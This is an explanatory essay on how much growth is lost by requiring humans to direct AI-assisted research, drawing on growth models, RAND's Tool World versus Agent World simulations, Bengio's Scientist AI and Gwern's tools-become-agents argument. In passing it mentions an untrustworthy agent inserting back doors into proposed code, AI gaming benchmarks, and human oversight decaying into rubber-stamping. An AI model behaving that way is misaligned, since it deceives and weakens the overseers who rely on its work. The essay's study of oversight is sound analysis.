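# The growth cost of keeping humans in charge of AI-assisted research

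## How research drives growth, and two ways AI can enter it

Artificial intelligence can help human researchers or replace them. In human-directed research, also called complement-only research, AI may do any amount of the work, but people choose the questions and approve the main steps. An autonomous AI researcher chooses, runs and judges projects without a person's approval at each main step. Allowing only human-directed research is one proposed way to make advanced AI safer. It resembles proposals for non-agentic AI, which answers, predicts or explains but pursues no goals of its own. If research would move faster without people in charge, this rule would slow progress. The acceleration penalty is the progress lost under the rule, compared with what autonomous AI researchers would achieve with the same technology.

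Suppose two countries have the same AI models, computers and scientists, but one requires people to direct all research. A chemist there can have an AI system read ten thousand papers and draft fifty experiments overnight, but she decides which ones to run. The other country lets AI systems make that decision too, and it can run as many of these systems as its data centres can support. How far the second country pulls ahead, and whether its lead keeps widening, depends on how research turns into growth.

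### Why growth needs ideas, and ideas need more and more research

A country can grow for a while by adding machines, but each additional machine adds less output than the last. Economists therefore trace long-run growth in income per person to technology, which they usually measure as total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets per unit of labour and capital combined. Technology comes from ideas, which are nonrival, meaning that one factory can use a design without stopping others from using it. In a survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Jones starts from the implication that doubling workers and machines doubles output if ideas stay the same, and more than doubles it if ideas increase too.

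In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers would then keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever, and adding more would permanently raise that rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that it fails nearly everywhere. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

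The whole economy shows the same pattern. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending on research and other intellectual products divided by the wage of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. By this measure, US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, has therefore dropped 41-fold. On these figures, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate steady. Research productivity has declined similarly for crops and drugs, and in more than 85 per cent of the listed firms in the sample.

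Two agricultural economists, Alston and Pardey, dispute this finding in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (2022). They argue that it rests on a particular way of counting ideas, in which a steady flow of ideas means steady percentage growth in TFP. They also challenge it with detailed evidence from US farming, which supplied some of its main examples. Bloom and colleagues partly agree about the counting, conceding that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. The definition matters little for the acceleration penalty, because the penalty concerns growth and not the number of ideas.

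A second, deeper challenge comes from a 45-year panel of patenting by US firms, built by Teresa Fort and four co-authors (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas*, 2026). They found that patents per unit of research input have been rising, and that the link from a firm's patents to its labour productivity has held fairly steady. They conclude that something common to all firms has been dragging growth down. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, infers in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that a large increase in AI-made ideas might not produce a boom, since the drag would remain. That seems right but incomplete. If a separate drag explains the flat growth, whole-economy data understate what an extra researcher contributes, and doing without AI researchers could reduce growth by more than those data suggest. The question remains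 open because patents are an imperfect count of ideas.

### The ideas production function

Growth economists put the relation between research and technology into one equation, the ideas production function. The version that Bloom and colleagues use to describe their evidence is

g = c × S × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate, in per cent a year. S is research effort, the effective number of researchers. The constant c sets the scale. The exponent b measures how fast research gets harder as technology advances. At b = 0 the equation is Romer's, and at higher values each advance increases the research effort needed for the next percentage gain.

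Suppose growth is steady. Then the right-hand side must be constant too, so S has to rise exactly fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−b). That gives the long-run growth rate:

long-run g = (growth rate of S) ÷ b

Sustained growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Economists call models of this kind semi-endogenous. They imply that growth may eventually slow, because research effort has grown faster than the population only by drawing in a larger share of the workforce, and that share cannot rise for ever. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020. With b at 3.1, research effort that grows 4 per cent a year sustains growth of 1.3 per cent. If effort grew only 1 per cent a year, growth would settle at 0.3 per cent.

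### AI as a complement and AI as a substitute

AI can enter this equation by two doors, and both of them lead to S. Write H for the number of human researchers.

As a complement, AI multiplies what each person can do:

S = m × H

If m is 2, every scientist does the work of two. As a substitute, AI adds researchers of its own:

S = H + k × C

where C is the computing power given to research and k is the number of AI researchers that one unit of computing power can run, each of them counted as one human. People still appear in the second equation, but nothing waits for them.

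If AI is a complement and m jumps permanently from 1 to 2, growth doubles at once because g is proportional to S. Technology then rises faster, so research gets harder sooner and growth falls back. In the long run S grows at the same rate as H, as it did before AI, so g returns to its old value. With b at 3.1 and human research effort growing 4 per cent a year, growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, then falls to 1.7 per cent after 17 years and 1.4 per cent after 50. Economists call this a level effect, because technology stays at a higher level and the country is permanently richer than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. A growth effect would change that rate. In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which adds saving and capital, population growth likewise drives the long-run rate, and the intensity of research mainly sets the level.

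The same equation gives the size of the level effect. Doubling research effort, S, multiplies the long-run level of technology, A, by 2^(1/b). The exponent 1/b is the returns to research effort, r, which is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. Doubling effort therefore multiplies the long-run level of technology by 4.7 if b is 0.45, but raises it by only about 25 per cent if b is 3.1.

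Much depends on the value of b. Research productivity is c × A^(−b), so it falls at b times the growth rate of technology, and dividing its rate of decline by that growth rate gives b. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell about 5 per cent a year while TFP grew about 1.5 per cent, and their 2017 table puts b at 3.4. The other value, 3.1, is the one *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes to them for 1930 to 2015. In a 2019 online appendix, Bloom and colleagues deflated research spending by other wage series and got 2.5 and 2.6. Across the range from 2.5 to 3.4, doubling research effort raises technology by 23 to 32 per cent, so the figure of 25 per cent is reasonable.

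The value of 0.45 has no such backing. It matches no estimate in the 2017 table or the 2019 appendix, and is best treated as an illustration of a field where research gets harder slowly. Moore's law is one such case, with a b of only 0.2, because chip density grew 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell about 7 per cent. For the productivity of the semiconductor industry, b is 0.3 in the appendix. Chip research needed 18 times as many people because the industry kept adding researchers, not because its ideas ran out unusually fast. Applying a semiconductor-like b to the whole economy will greatly overstate the gain from extra research.

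AI can also enter research as a substitute for human researchers. If human research effort grows 4 per cent a year, computing power grows 20 per cent, and AI researchers start at a tenth of the number of human ones, they outnumber people after about fifteen years. From then on, the growth rate of S approaches that of C, and long-run growth rises towards 20 ÷ 3.1, or 6.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.3 per cent for people alone. This result requires only that a country can build data centres faster than it can raise and train scientists, not that an AI system is a better scientist than a person.

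*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a much more extreme case. It uses a slightly different equation, in which duplicated work makes each extra researcher count for less, and assumes that effective research effort grows five-fold (which must mean five-fold a year to produce the stated result) for a decade after AI effort has matched human effort. Technology ends the decade about 50 times higher, an increase that would have taken more than 300 years at the old pace. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth in research effort, and the calculation doesn't establish that experiments, factories and trials could keep up.

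### How easily AI can take a researcher's place

The two equations are extremes, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, describes the cases between them. If AI gets 10 per cent cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 10 per cent more AI per researcher, the elasticity is one. If they increase it by more than that, the elasticity is above one, and AI can eventually do the research alone. If they increase it by less, the elasticity is below one, and however much AI a laboratory buys, its output cannot exceed some multiple of what its researchers can handle. This ceiling justifies treating m as fixed.

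When the elasticity is exactly one, the contrast between the two ways AI can enter research is no longer clear-cut. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses this elasticity to combine research tasks, with AI doing a fixed share and people the rest. If AI does half the tasks, each extra 1 per cent of computing power adds half a per cent to research effort, however much computing power there already is. At the earlier growth rates of 20 per cent a year for computing and 4 per cent for people, research effort grows 12 per cent a year and technology 3.9 per cent. This triples long-run growth even though people remain indispensable. In a related estimate, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) finds that deep learning makes research rely more heavily on capital, which could raise productivity growth in the affected fields to between 1.7 and 2 times its average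 over the past 70 years.

Human-directed research therefore produces only a level effect if AI cannot make human judgement go further, because m then has a ceiling. If m can keep rising with computing power, the country that keeps people in charge still gets a growth effect, but a smaller one. Direct measurements of the elasticity for AI are scarce. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing economies, found no such measurements for Latin America and explored values from 0.8 to 1.6 for AI and formal workers, which includes values both below and above one. Those workers are not researchers, so the range is only a hint about research.

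### Four ways to state the penalty

Writers give the acceleration penalty in different units, which makes their figures look further apart, or closer together, than they are. The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses percentage points of growth, an income ratio and multiples of annual GDP for the same model. Four measures cover most of what the literature reports. An invented example shows how they relate. Two countries start with equal incomes, and for 20 years the one that requires humans to direct research grows 2 per cent a year while the other grows 4 per cent.

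| Measure | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in growth rates | Annual growth without the rule, minus annual growth with it | 2 percentage points |
| Ratio of income levels | Income without the rule, divided by income with it, at a set date | 1.47 after 20 years |
| Years of delay | Extra time the restricting country needs to reach the income the other has at that date | 19.6 years |
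| Present value | Income lost in each year, discounted to today and added up | 3.2 times the starting year's income, at a 5 per cent discount rate |

The ratio is (1.04 ÷ 1.02)²⁰. The delay can be measured in two ways. After 20 years, the faster country's income is 2.19 times its starting level. The slower country, growing at 2 per cent a year, takes 39.6 years to get there, a delay of almost 20 years. But the faster country passed the slower one's final income in about its tenth year, which puts the delay at about ten years. A claim that one country is "ten years behind" or "twenty years behind" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

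Present value is the most sensitive of the four measures to its assumptions. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 3 per cent raises the loss from 3.2 to 4.1 years' worth of starting income. The year-20 cut-off matters even more. If both countries grow at 2 per cent for ever after that, the gap between them persists, and counting it raises the loss at the 5 per cent rate from 3.2 to about 12 years' worth.

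Level effects and growth effects also affect these measures differently. Suppose the rule deprives a country of a one-off doubling of research effort and nothing else. The gap in growth rates then shrinks to zero, while the income ratio settles at 2^(1/b), if income moves in step with technology. That ratio is about 4.7 when b is 0.45 and 1.25 when b is 3.1. The delay settles at the time research effort takes to double without AI, which is about 17 years when it grows 4 per cent a year. The delay doesn't depend on b, because a low b increases the lost income but also makes the country catch up faster. If the rule deprives a country of a growth effect, the ratio and the delay both increase for as long as computing power does.

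These calculations all assume that no ideas pass between the two countries. But ideas are nonrival, so the restricting country could copy much of what the other country's AI researchers discover, and it would lose less income than the table shows. If every country adopted the rule, there would be nobody to copy from, and the loss would be as large as the table shows.

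## What it means to keep humans in charge of research

In the two-country example, one government requires people to direct all research. Some wordings of that requirement would hardly slow research, while others would remove most of the speed that AI makes possible.

### Agency, autonomy and substitution

An AI system has agency if it pursues goals, and autonomy if it acts without waiting for approval. Substitution means doing work that would otherwise need a researcher. Much of the confusion about keeping humans in charge comes from treating these three properties as one.

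An AI model could replace many researchers without having any agency. Suppose a model takes any chemical structure and returns the probability that the compound will bind to a given protein. It has no goals and runs only when somebody uses it. A company that once employed 200 chemists to make and test compounds might now need only ten, to make the few that score well.

*When AI builds itself*, by Claude developer Anthropic, describes engineers who decide what to build and leave AI agents to write, run and repair the code. One employee had written no code for about five months. These agents pursue a goal for hours and replace the programmer, but a person still chose the project. Autonomy can also exist without agency. A robotic laboratory can work through a fixed list of 10,000 tests overnight without a person approving each one, but it has no goal of its own.

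Safety researchers worry mainly about agency and autonomy, because they fear a system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. Making chemists redundant does not in itself create that danger. Growth depends on whether AI substitutes for people so fully that output no longer depends on them. If ten chemists now do the work of 200, AI has replaced 190 people, but in the growth equation it is still a complement, with m equal to 20, because output still depends on the ten.

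Anthropic describes how its staff's work changes as they gain experience. Junior employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. An AI system could replace people at the first two levels while humans still choose the problems, and a rule that keeps humans in charge is mostly a rule about who makes that choice.

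### What the main proposals would forbid

The best-developed design for capable AI without agency is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of actions a system can take. They argue that loss of control requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goals and limits the actions to answering questions.

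The system has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories that might explain the data and weights each one by its fit and simplicity. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories. If two equally good theories disagree completely about whether a reaction will explode, the machine puts the chance of an explosion at 50 per cent, whereas an ordinary neural network might give the prediction of only one theory with full confidence. The preference for simplicity also penalises hidden goals, because a theory with ten extra bits of secret instructions starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without them.

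The same machinery can choose experiments. Researchers learn nothing from an experiment if every plausible theory predicts the same result, and they gain one bit of information if it cleanly separates two equally likely theories. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to favour informative experiments, screen out the dangerous ones, and have people perform or simulate the rest. The results then go back into the data, and the cycle repeats.

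This division of labour is odd for anyone who wants humans in charge, because AI picks the experiment and people do the bench work. The arrangement at Anthropic is the reverse. A laboratory could follow the whole cycle without any agentic AI and still have no person exercising scientific judgement.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI for AI research, which they list as one of its three main uses, alongside general science and guarding against unsafe agents. Human scientists would use the system to work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. Bengio and colleagues prefer Scientist AI to an agent for this job because an untrustworthy agent might insert a back door into the code it proposes.

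Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, and LawZero's later work allows a larger role for agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply their safety argument to a central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Any agency the system needs is written into ordinary program code around the Predictor, which people can read and audit. The paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with him, the plan is to use Scientist AI first as an independent guardrail and later as the basis for agents.

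LawZero therefore draws the line between hidden and auditable goals rather than between people and machines. An autonomous researcher made of audited code around an honest Predictor could satisfy LawZero even if no person approved any of its projects, but it would still break a rule requiring humans to direct research.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the main advocate of Tool AI, draws the line elsewhere. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025) calls for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The essay's website defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says nobody should build such systems until developers can guarantee that they are secure. Island Problem's *Tool AI*, a secondary account, names the physicist Max Tegmark as another advocate and describes a stricter version,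 with separate systems for medical research, climate modelling and logistics, each powerful only in its own field.

Read literally, a ban on the combination permits any two of the three properties. It would allow an autonomous laboratory that can only discover antibiotics, because the laboratory lacks generality, even though no person approves its experiments. It would also allow a highly intelligent general adviser that never acts on its own. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* says that AI must remain a human tool, which suggests a stricter reading. Under the literal reading, the growth cost depends on how much of science can be divided into narrow fields. Requiring human-directed research would rule out the antibiotics laboratory but permit a general agent that worked under human direction.

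### The argument that tools will become agents

The best-known criticism of such proposals is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Its economic argument is that keeping a person involved slows decisions down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. The better the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person, and eventually even a somewhat worse program that needs no person becomes the better choice.

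In chess contests that let players consult programs, people gradually gave up choosing the moves. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings.

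Gwern adds a more surprising technical argument that agents will also be better at knowing things. An agent can do everything a tool does, because it can always choose not to act, and it can do more where acting helps. For example, it can choose its own data. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a compound breaks down. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of 100 attempts, but halving the remaining range each time takes seven. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. If both arguments hold, people who use agents will beat people who use tools at both acting and understanding, so an agreement to use only tools will be unstable.

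Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan may find that the plan should include using the tool itself as an agent. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that. Bengio agrees at least that there is a commercial incentive to build agents. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying about AI agents, "That's where they can make the fast buck."

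The technical argument shows that an agent can match any tool, but not how much better it will be. Most of the actions on Gwern's list are also small, such as choosing which part of an image to examine again, how long to keep computing, or which example to label next. None of these needs a goal in the outside world, and a chemist can approve the halving procedure as easily as a fixed list of temperatures. Human-directed research would keep much of the agent's advantage, and would lose it only where the next choice is large enough to need a person.

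Scientist AI is another reply, since its experiment generator seeks informative data without any reward for outcomes in the world. But it is largely unproven. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper sets out what preparing the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that critics fear Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

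A tool may also pick up agency from its training data. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. To address this danger, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that the training data should separate facts from communication. If a web page contains a threat, the system learns that somebody wrote it, and has no reason to learn to make threats. The design is sensible, but we don't yet know whether it works at the scale of today's leading models.

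The economic argument is harder to answer, but it is stronger in some fields than in others. A trading program decides in a fraction of a second, so any human involvement would account for most of the delay. If a cell culture takes eight weeks, a day spent on approval adds less than 2 per cent to the total time. The argument is strongest in software and AI research, where many experiments take minutes.

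### How human time limits the speed-up

What a rule costs therefore depends largely on how much human time it requires. If people must do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest instantly, a project still takes h times as long as it used to. The speed-up is at most

1 ÷ h

If a rule keeps 20 per cent of the work human, research can speed up at most fivefold, however fast AI does the rest. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The calculation treats human time as irreplaceable, which is the extreme case of a low elasticity of substitution.

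AI would be unable to do some of the work even without the rule, so the rule's effect depends on how that cap compares with the limit that would apply anyway. If AI could not do 15 per cent of the work, research could speed up by at most 6.7 times without the rule, and the rule lowers that limit by a factor of 1.3. If AI could do all but 2 per cent, the limit without the rule is 50 times, and the same rule lowers it by a factor of 10. Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do matters as much as the strictness of the rule.

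A hypothetical project shows how this works under four rules, ordered from strictest to least strict. Before AI, people spent 1,000 hours on the project's 200 steps.

| Rule | What people still do | Human hours | Highest speed-up under the rule | Slowdown if AI can't do 15% | Slowdown if AI can't do 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only suggests | Carry out the work with AI's advice | 500 | 2 | 3.3 times | 25 times |
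| AI executes, people approve each step | Spend an hour checking each step | 200 | 5 | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| People approve each project | Study the plan and the result | 20 | 50 | None | None |
| People set priorities and audit samples | Spend two hours per project on average | 2 | 500 | None | None |

The purely non-agentic form of Scientist AI belongs in the top row. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 belongs under project approval because people chose an AI safety problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while AI agents designed every experiment. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would cap the speed-up at between 11 and 100 times.

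The two strictest rules certainly count as human-directed research. Project approval also counts if the plan and the result are the main steps that people have to approve. The loosest rule doesn't count, because it lets AI choose, run and judge most projects while people see only a sample. The acceleration penalty may therefore be large or close to zero depending on what counts as a main step, and an estimate that doesn't specify this is hard to interpret.

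The table assumes that the required human hours also cover whatever AI could not do anyway, but sometimes they won't. If growing plants takes 15 per cent of a project's original time and approvals take another 20 per cent, one after the other, the project takes 35 per cent of its original time. The speed-up falls to 2.9, and the rule slows the project by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.3. If people can check the next steps while the plants grow, the factor returns to 1.3.

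AI does not work instantly either. If it does its share s times as fast as people did, the speed-up is

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If AI could do all but 2 per cent of the work, step-by-step approval would slow research by only 18 per cent when AI is twice as fast as people. The slowdown would grow to a factor of 2.4 when AI is ten times as fast as people, and to a factor of 7 when it is a hundred times as fast. A developer who tried the rule with today's models could therefore badly underestimate how much it would slow research a few years later.

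Waiting for approvals can take longer than doing the research without AI. If a reviewer answers each of the 200 approval requests on the next working day, the hypothetical project takes 200 working days. One person working eight-hour days without AI would have finished it in 125. The AI system can work on other projects while it waits, so the laboratory's total output need not fall, but anyone who needs this result quickly would be better off without the rule or with a reviewer on the night shift.

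The multiplier on what each researcher can do, m, cannot exceed 1/h. With b at 3.1, a permanent ten-fold difference in research effort makes technology about 2.1 times as high in the long run, and a difference of 1.3 times makes it about 10 per cent higher. These differences change the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, assuming the share of research that AI cannot do stays fixed. If that share keeps shrinking towards zero while the rule holds h at 20 per cent, the gap widens without limit and the rule lowers the growth rate too.

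### When approval costs almost nothing

A rule can also seem to slow research very little because people have stopped applying it. An approver who spends one minute on each of the 200 steps uses 3.3 hours, which raises the cap from 5 to 300, though people still formally approve every step. Gwern sees signs of this in the US drone programme, where a shortage of pilots pressures the people overseeing drones to become rubber stamps. People may also lose the skill to object, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

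A laboratory can test whether human approval is real by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the genuine ones and counting how many the approver stops. Without that count, a laboratory's report that human approval barely slows it down is weak evidence that real approval causes little delay.

AI reviewers make the question harder because they give people a good reason to spend less time checking. Suppose an AI system reads all 200 steps and flags 20 of them. The approver spends an hour on each flagged step and three minutes on each of the others. The total is 29 hours, which gives a cap of 34, almost seven times the cap for full checking. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its code, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs had reached users despite the existing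 checks, so the reviewer is a useful addition. The estimate doesn't show how many errors the reviewer would miss that a person would catch, and a reviewer built on the same model as the code's author may miss the same errors the author did.

A human reviewer remains in charge only if a step needs their explicit approval to go ahead. LawZero's guardrail, by contrast, is a veto. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer when the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the system refuses because it estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm. An experiment that passes such a check may be harmless and still waste a year, so under human-directed research a person has to judge whether it is worth running.

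In mathematics, approval that takes little human time can still be sound. A proof assistant is a program that checks every line of a formal proof against fixed rules, so an AI system can write 10,000 lines that nobody needs to read. The mathematician picks the theorem and confirms that its formal statement means what she intended, which may take an hour. h is tiny even though she approves everything that needs her judgement, and checking the proof doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote it. Few other fields have a comparable check. No program can certify that a drug works, and when AI systems improve a model's score on a benchmark, somebody still has to find out whether the model got better or the system found a flaw in the test.

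## An estimate of the whole gap: RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Any estimate of the growth lost by keeping people in charge has to start from a specific rule about what AI may do. Sytsma, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, compared two extremes. In what he calls Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can take over any job, including a researcher's, and make copies of itself. He simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 and found that Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. That gap reflects much more than the effect of keeping people in charge of research, because Tool World also prevents AI from taking over any other job.

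### How the two economies work

Both economies start in 2025 with the same population, machines and technology. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is technology and L is the number of human workers. Ten per cent more machines adds 3.4 per cent to output, and 10 per cent more workers or better technology adds 6.4 per cent. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

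Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + w × N))^0.65

N is the number of agents and w is the number of human workers each one is worth, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. An agent running nonstop works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, and for the upper limit Sytsma also assumes it is about twice as productive per hour. Because the equation adds agents to people, the economy can keep growing even if the human workforce doesn't.

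For research he uses the ideas production function with b at 0.45:

g = c × S × A^(−0.45)

His printed equation lacks the minus sign, but his explanation requires it, since he describes research as getting harder when technology advances. The two worlds differ in how they produce research effort, S. In Tool World, AI raises the output of each human researcher by a fixed fraction t, between 0.1 and 0.9:

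S = (1 + t) × H

In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside the human ones:

S = H + q × M

M is the number of agents doing research, and q, between 1 and 20, is how many human researchers each one is worth. Human researchers, H, are 0.5 per cent of the workforce in 2025, and their share grows by 1.8 per cent a year.

The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = x × C

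The conversion rate x is the least certain number in the model. Sytsma measures computing in petaflop-days, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for 24 hours. He uses an estimate that the human brain also runs at 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a working year of 2,087 hours takes 87 petaflop-days, while his most efficient agent needs about 100 and his least efficient needs 100,000.

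Each year the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP on computing hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15 per cent. By 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, x also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which is how the model represents agents that build and improve other agents. Cheaper hardware then increases the number of agents a dollar supports in two ways, by buying more hardware and by raising x. In the most extreme case, a dollar supports more than 600 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025, and in the mildest case about 36 times as many.

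Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times in each world, drawing the uncertain numbers by a method that samples every part of each range. Most of the ranges for AI are guesses, as he says, so an average over the runs is not a forecast. The results also depend on the distribution he drew each number from, which he doesn't specify for x. If he drew x evenly, agents fall in the most efficient tenfold part of a thousandfold range in about nine runs in ten, compared with a third of runs if he drew it evenly on a logarithmic scale.

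### What the simulations found

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, no AI = 1 | Mean output in 2045, Tool World = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

The result in the last column, that autonomous AI makes an economy more than three times as large within 20 years, doesn't describe a typical run. After 20 years, an economy that grows 4.6 per cent a year is only 1.65 times as large as one that grows 2.0 per cent a year. Even the mean growth rates imply a ratio of 2.1.

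A few extreme runs account for the difference. If 999 runs ended with a ratio of 1.65 and one ended with a ratio of 1,900, the average would be 3.55. Sytsma reports runs in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World, and warns against taking them literally. The median gap in growth, 2.6 points, is a better guide to what the model usually produces.

That is still a lot of growth. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts predicted US growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050 if AI capabilities advance extremely rapidly by 2030. Agent World's median is more than one percentage point higher, and its mean is more than two points higher.

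Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2 per cent of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma's explanation is that agents in these runs are few and inefficient. Another reason may be that Agent World's human researchers have no AI tools in the equations. The factor (1 + t) appears only in Tool World, although he describes AI as assisting researchers in both. A country that permits agents would be unlikely to take away its scientists' existing software, so these runs are not evidence that banning agents could speed up growth.

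To find out which assumptions matter most, he trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from the inputs. He then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of computing mattered most, but investment in computing and the research productivity of agents were also important. All three determine how much AI labour the economy can buy. Across the runs, ten times as many agents goes with about 7 points more growth.

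This ranking can't show how much b matters, because b hardly varies between runs. In the model, b changes by at most 0.03 as agents take over research. But Sytsma found that changing this adjustment by 0.01 can shift the growth gap by nearly a percentage point, and by up to three points near the ends of the range.

### The jump above 90 per cent

Sytsma also sorted the runs by the share of researchers who are AI agents. Where agents make up less than a quarter, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up more than 90 per cent, Agent World grows much faster by 2045, but the report gives three different figures for the gap: more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, more than 30 in the results section, and 25 or more in Sytsma's summary. All three are very large, but none is precise enough to rely on.

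He concludes that a country which only partly adopts AI researchers may get only a fraction of the benefit. If so, a compromise between people and agents would achieve little. But measuring adoption by the agents' share of researchers makes the change look more sudden than it is. With 100 human researchers and agents that are each as good as one of them, a 10 per cent share takes 11 agents, a 50 per cent share takes 100, and a 90 per cent share takes 900. Going from 10 to 50 per cent therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.8, while going from 50 to 90 per cent raises it by a factor of five. Going from 90 to 99 per cent, which takes 9,900 agents, raises it by a factor of ten. Growth that rises smoothly with the number of agents will therefore appear to jump when plotted against their share.

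The share is also a result of the simulation rather than a policy choice. Agents reach 90 per cent of researchers in runs where computing is plentiful and agents are cheap. Cheap agents also work in offices and factories, so some of the extra growth in those runs doesn't come from research. To measure how partial adoption affects growth, Sytsma would have had to keep agents equally cheap and limit how many could do research, but he didn't run that experiment.

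### What the 3.8 points include

In Tool World, AI can't work on its own in any job, including research. It can help a person drive a truck, keep accounts or answer phones, but it can't do those jobs alone. A rule that only required humans to direct research would still allow AI to do this other work unaided.

AI workers alone could explain a typical gap between the two worlds. Suppose Agent World has as many agents as human workers by 2045, each as productive as one person. Labour doubles, and output rises by 57 per cent with no extra ideas or machines. The median growth rates imply a gap of 65 per cent. If each agent does the work of 5.5 people, the middle of the range, agents numbering about a fifth of the human workforce would produce that gap. Research may also contribute, but we can't work out how much from the total. Sytsma also gives no rule for dividing agents between research and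 other work.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work will matter more than automating research. Besides reasoning, they say, a researcher must act independently, handle images and other kinds of data, and keep track of a long project. They expect that an AI able to do all that could also do most other jobs, which make up far more of the economy. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary and critique of their essay, they also point out that research and development has historically contributed only about 20 per cent of the growth in labour productivity.

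If they are right, a country could require people to direct research and still get most of Agent World's benefits. Their argument is stronger over 20 years than over a longer period, because extra workers add to output immediately, while extra ideas accumulate and everyone can use them.

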